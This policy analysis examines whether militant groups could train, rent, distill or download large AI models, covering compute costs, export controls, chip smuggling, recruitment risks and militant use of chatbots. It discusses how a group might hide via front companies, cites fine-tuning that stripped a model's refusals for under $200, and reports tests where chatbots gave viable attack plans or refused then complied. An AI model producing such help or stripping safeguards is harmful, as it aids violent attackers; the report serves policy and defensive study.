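| Loyalty over skill | Aum depended on one capable chemist; evidence from other groups is thin | Strongly: the group needs more specialists than its trusted members are likely to include |
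| Disruption by police or armies | Aum dismantled its facilities in 1990; al-Qaeda lost its laboratory in 2001 | Less for completed work, which fits on portable drives, but strongly for staff and chips |
| Money concentrated in one attempt | Traffickers lost an unfinished $10 million submarine near Bogotá in 2000 | Strongly: saved copies limit the cost of faults that engineers notice, but a hidden fault can waste the run |

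## Could a militant group obtain chips, power and engineers without being stopped?

A militant group that tried to buy thousands of chips and run them in its own territory would probably run out of money or attract attention before it finished. Renting chips for a small training run would be much easier to hide. The cloud company would supply the machines and the building, so the group would mainly have to pay anonymously and find capable engineers.

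### Renting chips or owning them

A group renting the 2,000 chips for the small training run needs a contract, about $7 million that a bank is willing to transfer, and engineers with laptops. The provider already has the electricity, the cooling and the network that lets the chips exchange results.

To own the chips, the group would need about 250 servers with eight chips each, plus fast switches and cables, storage for the training text, a cooled building, and technicians on site. Few companies make suitable chips and network equipment, so losing one supplier could stop the project. At list prices, the chips alone would cost about $60 million, and the 100,000 chips for the large run would cost $3 billion.

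### Electricity and what it gives away

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power draw by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 1.82, to cover the other hardware, and then by 1.14, to cover cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each chip accounts for about 1.45 kilowatts:

- 2,000 chips × 1.45 kilowatts = 2.9 megawatts, as much as about 2,400 American homes use on average
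- 100,000 chips × 1.45 kilowatts = 145 megawatts, as much as about 120,000 homes

These figures are slightly high. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that an eight-chip H100 server drew at most 8.4 kilowatts during training, below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. At 8.4 kilowatts per server, the two clusters would draw about 2.4 and 120 megawatts.

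Many factories use 3 megawatts, so a power company in an industrial city would have little reason to question another customer of that size. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 70 days of electricity would cost about $490,000, a small part of the total cost. The same cluster would be conspicuous in the places militant groups control. If it ran on diesel generators, it would burn roughly 19,000 liters a day, about one tanker truck's load every two days, and anyone watching the roads could see the deliveries.

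Nobody could hide the larger cluster. It would need slightly more electricity than the 140 megawatts that Gaza's only power plant was designed to produce. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* finds that the largest training runs already draw more than 100 megawatts and that their demand has been growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. Sites this big are visible from space. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used a September 2025 satellite image to judge that two buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were probably in full operation. An intelligence agency has better images and can intercept messages. But 250 servers fit inside an ordinary warehouse, and a satellite image of a warehouse reveals little unless an analyst already has a reason to look at it.

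### The law in late 2026

Until November 2026, American export controls covered the shipment of chips but generally not their remote use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power did not count as an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip abroad.

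The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The small run's cluster is more than twice the threshold.

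The rule mainly targets China, but the embargoed countries have long included Iraq, Lebanon and Somalia, so it would also cover a company openly based in Mogadishu. However, it depends on where a company is based, and a militant group could base a front company in a country that isn't embargoed. The rule also requires data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers, which might expose such a company by accident.

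Controls on the chips themselves work the same way. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in one of these countries, even if the company receives them elsewhere. The November 2026 rule extends licensing to all shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those to American companies. It also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses worldwide but which the government never enforced.

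Cloud companies have fewer obligations to report what their customers do. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced a bill in June 2026 that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of the members said the companies needed "legal clarity" to do so. Some exporters already have to check remote users, but only under particular licenses. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires exporters to list intended cloud users from eight places, including China, Iran and Russia.

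UN sanctions require every member state to freeze the assets of al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and their listed affiliates, and to stop anyone from supplying them with money or other economic resources. American law makes it a crime to knowingly give a listed foreign terrorist organization "material support", which includes services, equipment and expert advice. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. The US Treasury can fine companies that unknowingly do business with sanctioned customers, so banks and large cloud companies check their customers' names against sanctions lists.

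Such checks work best against people whose names are on a list. The payments may be a better clue. To rent chips, a group would have to convert checkpoint fees, livestock or real estate into millions of dollars, then send the money by bank transfer from a company with a believable source of income. Renting chips for a small training run would cost about 400 times as much as the Islamic State's $16,000 order for drone parts.

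### Export controls leak, but to whom?

Smugglers have moved far more chips than a small run needs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock and 330 times the small run's cluster. The true amount could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Prosecutors and reporters have described specific cases amounting to almost 300,000. The total is uncertain because Epoch AI assumes that most smuggling is never discovered, based partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

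The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the largest smuggling case. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers for the smugglers, and that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Super Micro made the servers, and one of its co-founders is among the accused. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that a broker pleaded guilty in November 2026, the co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and a third man is still at large.

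Two other cases are smaller but still involve more money than most militant groups could pay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner over at least $160 million worth of chips. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announces charges against the owner of a California technology company.

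| Case | Value | Quantity | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | About 80,000 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate | Customers in China |
| California company, charged October 2026 | More than $300 million | Not published | The Chinese government, according to the FBI |
| Texas company, 2024–2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | 1,776 chips believed to have reached China | China, Hong Kong and other destinations |
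| Taiwanese indictment, August 2026 | Not published | 74 of 130 servers | China |

No militant group appears as a buyer in any of these cases. That is only weak evidence that no group has bought smuggled chips, because Epoch AI looked only for chips going to China, and the Justice Department did not identify the "other destinations" in the Texas case. A militant group might also buy too few chips to interest investigators who work on China.

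The Chinese buyers had advantages that a militant group would lack. More than $50 million reached the Texas company by wire transfer from China, and reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, 2,000 chips would cost $90 million to $120 million, as much as al-Shabaab is usually thought to earn in a year.

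Orders of this size are unusual even in China's gray market. One seller told reporters that companies typically bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, though another described an order for 2,000. A broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker, about 2,400 chips by Epoch AI's count, was large enough that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. The gaps in export controls therefore help rich buyers backed by a government or an established company. The controls may still stop a militant group, mostly by raising the price of chips.

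### Would a small run on rented chips stand out?

The small run would probably not attract a cloud provider's attention. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, and the run would use about one in 4,500 of them. Arcee trained its large model on a cluster of about the same size, so a front company doing similar work would look like another small start-up. The provider can see how busy its chips are, but it normally has no reason to read a customer's data, and a general-purpose model is trained on much the same text whoever is paying.

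Governments have trouble tracking how AI chips are used, even when they try. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China is using American chips without a scheme for identifying customers. If the United States cannot track its main rival's use of chips, it would have even more trouble noticing an unknown company with one contract.

The opposing view is that the group would struggle to rent the chips without being noticed. A customer who wants 2,000 connected chips for 70 days usually has to negotiate with a salesperson, who will want to know whether the company can pay. A new firm with no product, no known investors and $7 million from an unclear source would invite questions. Its bank would have the same doubts and a legal duty to report them. The group's members may also be under surveillance already, so investigators could find the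 project without the cloud company's help. A provider that became suspicious could end the run at once by closing the account.

Nothing about the training run itself would give the group away, so its secrecy would depend on a believable company with a plausible source of money. Aum Shinrikyo's programmers and the Islamic State's drone buyers both hid whom they worked for, but the programmers were receiving money, which arouses less suspicion than spending it, and the drone buyers placed small orders. A well-prepared group would still have a reasonable chance of renting the chips, though perhaps not of keeping them through months of experiments and the final run.

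### Finding the engineers

The published credits for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and DeepSeek V3 list about 1,400 contributors in total. Dozens of other organizations have also trained large models, so probably at least several thousand people worldwide have relevant experience, though many of them have worked on only one part of the process. Twenty people would be a tiny share of that total, but a militant group could not advertise for them.

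Companies compete fiercely for AI engineers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A militant group copying an older model would not need engineers in such demand. It might manage with people on the salaries that MiniMax or Z.ai pays, and an engineer who believed in the cause might accept much less. But few competent engineers would risk up to 20 years in prison for a salary they could earn legally.

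Each approach to an outsider also creates a risk of exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 people would tell the police. If the group approached 20 people, the chance that none of them would do so is about 36 percent. If it had to approach 100 because most refused, the chance would be less than 1 percent. Refusals were common when al-Qaeda looked for biologists. Recruiting through friends and relatives is safer, as the Islamic State's drone program suggests, but it limits the group to the few engineers its members already know.

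A front company could avoid this problem by hiring engineers who did not know whom they were working for. They would be doing ordinary work and would break no law unless they learned the truth. But employees see more of a business than its customers do, and over several months they would meet the managers, ask who the investors were, and wonder why the company had no plan to sell its model. Some might then leave, as suppliers to the Islamic State's camera project did, or call the police. Losing two or three specialists in the middle of a training run could do as much damage as losing the chips.

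The group could instead train its own members, since practicing on small models is cheap and legal. This is the safest route but also the slowest. The group would have to keep the trainees alive and committed for years before they were useful, and even then they would have no experience with a large training run.

### Obstacles at each scale

For a small run on rented chips, engineers are probably the hardest thing to get, followed by a way to pay that does not expose the group. Export controls hardly matter unless the group's company is in an embargoed country, and the provider supplies the electricity. If a group insisted on owning its chips, the first obstacle would usually be money. Any group that could afford them would still need a site with reliable power, and the groups that control territory mostly control places without it.

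A group could also run a follower lab's program on rented chips, but it could not keep the program secret for long. The program would involve hundreds of employees and contracts worth more than $100 million a year, and the company would have to explain every year where its money came from. A group could not afford the large run, with or without controls. Even if it had the money, only a few providers could supply 100,000 connected chips, and they would know a customer of that size very well.

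Most of these obstacles depend on someone already considering the group dangerous. Before March 1995, Aum was a legal religious organization with a large computer business, and it was not on any sanctions list. A group in the same position today could rent 2,000 chips in its own name.

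## Do falling costs and AI agents bring training within reach?

If training costs keep falling to a third of their level each year, by about 2031 several militant groups could afford to train a model as good as one that costs $100 million today. The leading companies would be much further ahead by then, and the groups could download a better model for free as long as developers kept publishing weights. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, could also reduce the number of engineers a group needs, but it would probably still need some.

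### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The cost of training the best model of the day grows 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The leading companies use five times as much computing each year, while chips provide only about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database but finds slower growth. The most expensive training run in the database cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, or roughly a doubling each year.

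Reaching a fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time because chips, algorithms and training data improve. For example, Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimates that OpenAI's original training run for GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model with a slightly higher score in three hours for about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

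Researchers disagree widely about how fast the computing needed to train larger models is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is a factor of 10, but he thinks anything from 2 to 50 is plausible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a factor of 16 to 60 for recent models. MIRI is a research institute whose staff have proposed an international ban on the largest training runs.

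The estimates vary so much partly because developers often keep secret how much computing they used, so a few unusual models can change the result. Some of the fastest estimates may also include models that learned from the outputs of larger ones, which somebody else had already paid to train. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold yearly fall, because that rate would make DeepSeek V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the two designs are not very different.

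Costs could also fall much more slowly for a group with a fixed budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the savings between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs much more than small ones. Companies benefited partly because their budgets were growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates from the same data that savings available at any scale came to only about 9 percent a year. Combined with better chips, that would cut the total cost by a factor of about 1.6 a year. This estimate probably understates the decline, because the experiments were less than a millionth the size of the small run and left out the later stages of training.

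A threefold yearly fall in total cost is a reasonable middle value. At that rate, matching a $100 million model four years later would cost $100 million ÷ 3⁴, or about $1.2 million. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | $63 million | $39 million | $15 million |
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | $1.2 million |
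| 10 times | $10 million | $1 million | $10,000 |

### When each group could afford it

A group can't spend all its money on a model. Aum spent about 7 percent of its reported wealth on chemical and biological weapons, and few groups have been as devoted to a technical project, so a tenth is a generous limit. The number of years until a group can afford a model is then:

Years = log(cost today ÷ a tenth of the group's money) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

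The next table applies this to a model that costs $100 million in December 2026. The historical groups stand for equally rich groups today.

| Group and its money, in 2025 dollars | A tenth of it | Falling 1.6 times a year | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2014 revenue: up to $2.6 billion | $260 million | Already | Already | Already |
| Al-Shabaab, yearly revenue: $100 million | $10 million | 2031 | 2029 | 2027 |
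| Al-Qaeda, yearly budget before September 2001: $55 million | $5.5 million | 2033 | 2029 | 2028 |
| JNIM, 2025 ransom: $50 million | $5 million | 2033 | 2029 | 2028 |
| Islamic State, core reserves in 2025: $10 million | $1 million | 2036 | 2031 | 2028 |

For the $1.1 billion large run, the dates in the table would be about five years later at the slowest rate, two years later at the middle rate and one year later at the fastest. All these dates are optimistic for the group, because they assume that it can rent chips, that the $100 million includes experiments and failed attempts, and that engineers cost nothing.

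By the same arithmetic, some older models are already affordable to train. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's training run cost about $40 million. If that cost has fallen by a factor of three each year since March 2023, it would now be below $1 million, which even the Islamic State's core organization could spare.

A group that waits for training costs to fall will probably be able to download a comparable open-weight model before it can afford to train one. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in cyber capabilities is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If these gaps last, a group that waited until 2029 to train a model as good as a leading one from 2026 could have downloaded an equivalent in 2027.

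A group with a fixed budget would also fall further behind the leading companies, even as its own models improved. Suppose the cost of training the best model grows 3.5-fold each year, while the cost of reaching any given capability falls threefold. At any moment, matching a leading model that is one year newer would then cost 3.5 × 3 = 10.5 times as much. Because the group's costs fall only threefold each year, it would make less than half a year of the leaders' progress in that time, and its lag would grow by about six months.

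### What distillation saves

Distillation is one reason latecomers can catch up cheaply. A developer sends a strong model many questions and tasks, saves its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns faster because the answers are cleaner and more relevant than ordinary web text. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance and took 3 percent of the computing. The 3 percent doesn't include the computing used to train the original.

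The savings are smaller for large, general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation cuts the computing needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Smaller models also retain less of the original model's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, while a model with 32 billion weights that learned from R1 scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Both started as Qwen models that Alibaba had trained, so distillation improved them but did not replace the original training.

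Chinese companies have used distillation on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, against Anthropic's rules. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from these exchanges, and about 4 billion are enough to distill R1.

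MiniMax's spending on research and development still rose sharply in 2026. An estimate of a militant group's costs therefore shouldn't subtract a further saving for distillation from a follower lab's budget, which probably already reflects that saving.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. It is unclear how much distillation affected the original V3, since the agencies' list of source models includes some, such as Grok 4, that came out months after V3.

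Companies can refuse to serve customers who do this. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, and detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. But resellers replace banned accounts quickly, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026, more than twice MiniMax's total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

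Refusing service has evidently not stopped large companies. It would be a bigger problem for a militant group, which has less money for resellers and more to fear from an investigation. The group could avoid being refused by distilling an open-weight model on its own chips, but it would then already have a better model than the one it was training.

### Can AI agents replace the engineers?

A militant group would probably find engineers harder to get than rented chips, so AI agents could help it more than cheaper training does. Agents are also getting cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

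Studies show that AI agents are improving rapidly at AI research, mostly on well-defined work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months. The tasks include machine-learning research, but they have clear goals and automatic scoring, and the longest one METR has timed with people took 18.5 hours. A 70-day training run is much longer, and its faults may not show up in any automatic score.

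OpenAI's programmers seem to be getting more done. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the people who work on Codex, the company's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. But they are experts, so their gains are weak evidence of what agents could do for beginners.

Tadepalli's mathematical model of AI research gives a rough idea of how many experts a team would still need. He assumes that research consists of many different tasks, some of which only people can do. If AI labor on the other tasks were unlimited, the most a team could produce would be:

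Maximum output = number of researchers ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Nobody has measured it for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from models of the wider economy. With that value, two engineers could match a team of 20 once AI could do about 59 percent of the tasks. That share would be 90 percent if σ were zero and 32 percent if it were 0.83, the ends of Tadepalli's range. In each case, a group with no engineers would produce nothing until AI could do every task.

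This calculation applies a model of leading companies to a tiny team, and it assumes that the two engineers could do every remaining task themselves. Its main lesson is that agents would help a group with a few good engineers far more than a group with none. Tadepalli also doubts that adding more workers can make up for a lack of ability. He points out that no crowd of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and many copies of a weak AI model have the same problem.

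The best evidence that agents can replace technical staff for people with bad intentions comes from computer crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist using stolen access to AI models, several criminals, and a state spy. Each attacked many victims in campaigns that, by Anthropic's account, would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they may not be typical. Intruders also learn quickly whether an attempt has worked, whereas a training team may not discover a mistake for weeks.

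Someone training a model has to choose its design and data, judge whether an early score can be trusted, and decide when to abandon a run. AI agents can advise on all of this, but a leader without experts could not tell good advice from bad, and following bad advice could cost millions of dollars.

Agents would still make a project easier to hide, because the group would need fewer people. In the earlier illustration, approaching two people instead of 20 would raise the chance that nobody told the police from 36 to 90 percent. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments could not restrain AI development by tracking human researchers once AI systems could do the research. The shortage of willing engineers would then no longer hold back militant groups.

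The leading companies would probably benefit from such systems first. Epoch AI points out that these companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if their computing advantage stayed the same.

### Does an old capability still matter?

A group that matched a 2026 model in 2029 would face defenders with 2029 models. By then, software companies might have used newer AI to fix the weaknesses that the older model could find. A weapon also gives less of an advantage once everybody has it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives the example of cheap drones in Ukraine, whose early advantage faded when both sides adopted them. But defenders still had to buy expensive countermeasures against cheap attacks, so a weapon can keep costing its victims money after it stops being new.

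Whether defenders can keep up depends on whether the harm comes from an attacker's absolute capability or its capability relative to theirs. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose budget is fixed. They prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum score, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly. On a measure with no maximum, the richer developer may stay ahead forever.

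In chess, for example, a program on a cheap smartphone can now beat any human champion. A stronger program therefore gives its owner no further advantage against people, though it still beats weaker programs.

In much of cyber conflict, attackers and defenders both use AI, and the side with the better system has the advantage. Other harms depend less on which side has the better model. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that guiding a beginner through important steps toward a chemical or biological weapon may be one of them. A model that can do that reliably is no less dangerous because better models exist. Defenders could respond with vaccines, detection and stronger hospitals, but these take years to prepare and must be in place before an attack.

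For harms of this kind, the cost of training can only delay a group, though the delay could be long. The cost of matching a $100 million model would fall to $1,000 in about five years at the tenfold rate, ten at the threefold rate, and almost 25 at the slowest. In Barnett's extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip, and governments could no longer prevent this by monitoring large clusters.

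## If militant groups can use existing models, what follows for releasing weights?

If a militant group cannot train a large model, a developer that publishes weights may give it something it could not have made. How much a release adds depends on what the group can already use. By late 2026, militants were using commercial chatbots for tasks ranging from translation to attack planning. The case for withholding weights is therefore strongest when a model has a dangerous ability that no available model offers, and weak when a group could download a similar model.

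### What militant groups do with AI

Propaganda is the best-documented use, partly because groups publish it. *Making nightmares into reality* (Klepper, 2025) reports that the Islamic State has made fake recordings of its own leaders reciting scripture and used AI to translate messages quickly. Klepper's information comes from SITE Intelligence Group, a company that monitors extremists online. The Soufan Center's *Assessment of the Global Terrorism Threat Landscape in Mid-2025* (2025) says that automated propaganda gives members of the Islamic State's Afghan branch more time to plan attacks abroad.

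Militant groups also use AI for recruitment. The UN's counter-terrorism chief said in February 2026 that they increasingly used it to radicalize and recruit people and deliberately targeted children (Global Issues, *Intensifying ISIL threat highlights need to step up counter-terrorism measures*, 2026). UN officials depend largely on what governments tell them, so such statements are better evidence that the practice is common than that it works. CSIS notes that most propaganda fails and many people who see extremist content reject it.

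In an article that Asia Times republished, Sara Harmouch compares al-Qaeda and the Islamic State using their propaganda, guides and strategic writings, along with documented uses of AI among their affiliates and supporters. She finds that both movements use AI for much the same practical purposes but think about it differently. The Islamic State's supporters want quick results. In June 2025 its Afghan branch declared that learning about AI was a religious duty for every Muslim. The branch later withdrew the religious label, reportedly because other jihadists mocked it, but kept the accompanying advice on avoiding surveillance and deepfakes.

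Al-Qaeda's supporters have also published a chatbot guide, and its Somali affiliate uses AI to translate its messages. But one pro-al-Qaeda outlet devoted six installments of a 2025 series to translations of Western essays on whether AI changes the nature of war. Harmouch connects this to al-Qaeda's belief that endurance matters more than technology. Movements write such material for their followers, so it is weaker evidence of what their fighters do. Still, a movement that expects to outlast its enemies' technology has little reason to spend millions of dollars training a model.

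Using AI to help with attacks is newer and more worrying. Indian investigators allege that an engineer in a cell linked to al-Qaeda used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives before a car bombing in Delhi killed 11 people in November 2025. ICCT, a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI (ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*). The London nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 public cases worldwide and links them to more than 70 deaths (Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026)).

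Antonia Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members are the most detailed account of how an organized group uses AI. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both Boko Haram factions set up AI units, where instructors used a projector to show selected members how the tools worked. ADF Magazine names ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek among the chatbots the factions used. Juelich met the interviewees in 2025 and early 2026, after they had left the group, so they described older models than today's.

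### Does AI make these groups more dangerous?

CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent but does not expect a large increase in sophisticated attacks. Much of the information was already online, and planning is only part of an attack. Untrained people often panic or make mistakes, and complex operations also require money, trust and experience. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, similarly thinks AI will be used in many more attacks without making them more successful, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Broekaert and Clarke question the common assumption that militants always adopt new technology faster than the agencies pursuing them.

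The opposing view starts from the argument in Klempner's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that extremists have lacked the ability to carry out mass-casualty attacks more than they have lacked the motive, and that AI is starting to supply the missing expertise. One of Juelich's interviewees said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026)).

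His experience was not universal. One Boko Haram faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. The Decoder reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The commanders evidently trusted the advice enough to risk their men's lives, but the riders also needed practice, which a chatbot could not give them.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested common chatbots and obtained viable attack plans (GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*). Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, identifies the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The test could not measure whether a group could carry out such a plan.

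Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist activity. About a third of the answers gave more useful help than a web search would. ICCT misreports this as a third of the models. The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. In another 15 percent, they began with a refusal or warning but then provided the content.

These results probably understate what a persistent person could get, because the testers asked each question once, in English, and never followed up. They also covered only 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse they had listed. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models failed the same organization's safety test in newer research.

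The lists of real cases are harder to interpret. The 70 deaths happened in attacks where somebody used AI, and many of those attacks might have happened without it. But the lists may also be incomplete. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), written for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center by the head of Tech Against Terrorism, warns that arrests and prosecutions lag months or years behind events, so any count misses recent cases.

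The two sides are partly answering different questions. CSIS asks whether terrorism as a whole is changing, while Juelich and Hadley ask whether AI makes particular tasks easier. A group could save a lot of time with AI without killing more people, at least at first. There is now strong evidence that militants find AI useful, but little evidence that it has made their attacks deadlier. Juelich describes Boko Haram's use of AI as conventional, though some former members told her the group had considered mass-casualty weapons.

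### Ways to get a model without training one

Commercial chatbots are the easiest option. Many are free, and a typical subscription costs about $20 a month. Analysts told DW that supporters of extremist groups have shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The $7 million for the small training run would buy a year's subscription for about 29,000 people.

The company can see what its customers ask, which is a disadvantage for the group. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes how the company found and stopped a series of cyber operations that used Claude. Boko Haram's use of chatbots shows that companies miss other misuse.

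Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately avoids this risk. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on the download site Hugging Face in May 2026, though many are variations on a few originals. The smallest run on an ordinary laptop, while the largest need rented or purchased servers, though far fewer than training requires.

Kimi K3, the Chinese model whose release intensified the dispute over open weights, has 2.8 trillion weights. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes. Three servers with eight H100 chips each could hold it, since together they have about 1.9 terabytes of memory. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $35,000 a month, so the money needed for the small training run would cover more than 16 years of rental. Buying the 24 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $720,000, compared with $60 million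 for the training cluster.

A group might not need its own servers. Hadley warns that somebody could run a frontier model without safeguards from a country with weak laws and sell access to anyone.

Fine-tuning adds little to the cost. Hadley cites researchers who removed nearly all of the refusals from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200, about 1/35,000 of the cost of the small training run. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that all of them could be tampered with. Altered models sometimes perform worse, and Hadley says nobody outside Moonshot AI, which made K3, knows how well the model's safeguards would survive.

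The cost of theft is harder to estimate than that of the other options. A group would have to break into a well-defended company or recruit an employee, copy a very large file without anyone noticing, and find servers to run the model. No militant group is publicly known to have done this. A group is more likely to benefit from someone else's leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

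| Route | Approximate cost | Main difficulty for the group | What the developer can do afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial chatbot | Free, or about $20 a month | Refusals and monitoring | Close the account and improve the safeguards |
| Small open-weight model | An ordinary computer | The model is less capable | Nothing |
| Largest open-weight models | About $35,000 a month to rent servers, or $720,000 for chips | Someone has to set up and run the servers | Nothing, though a cloud company can end the rental |
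| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Under $200 in one published case | The model may get worse | Nothing |
| Stolen weights | Unknown | Breaking in, then running the model | Protect its next model better |
| Small training run | $7 million, plus experiments and salaries | Engineers, secrecy and time | Nothing, because the group made the model |

Every option except theft is far cheaper than training.

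### Marginal risk

The harm a group could do with a model is a poor measure of what its release would change, because the group may already have an equivalent. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds:

Marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

The second term includes everything the group could do with search engines, commercial chatbots and older open-weight models. Yuri Neves, an analyst of online extremism, raised the same idea with DW, asking whether AI provides information a person could not get otherwise.

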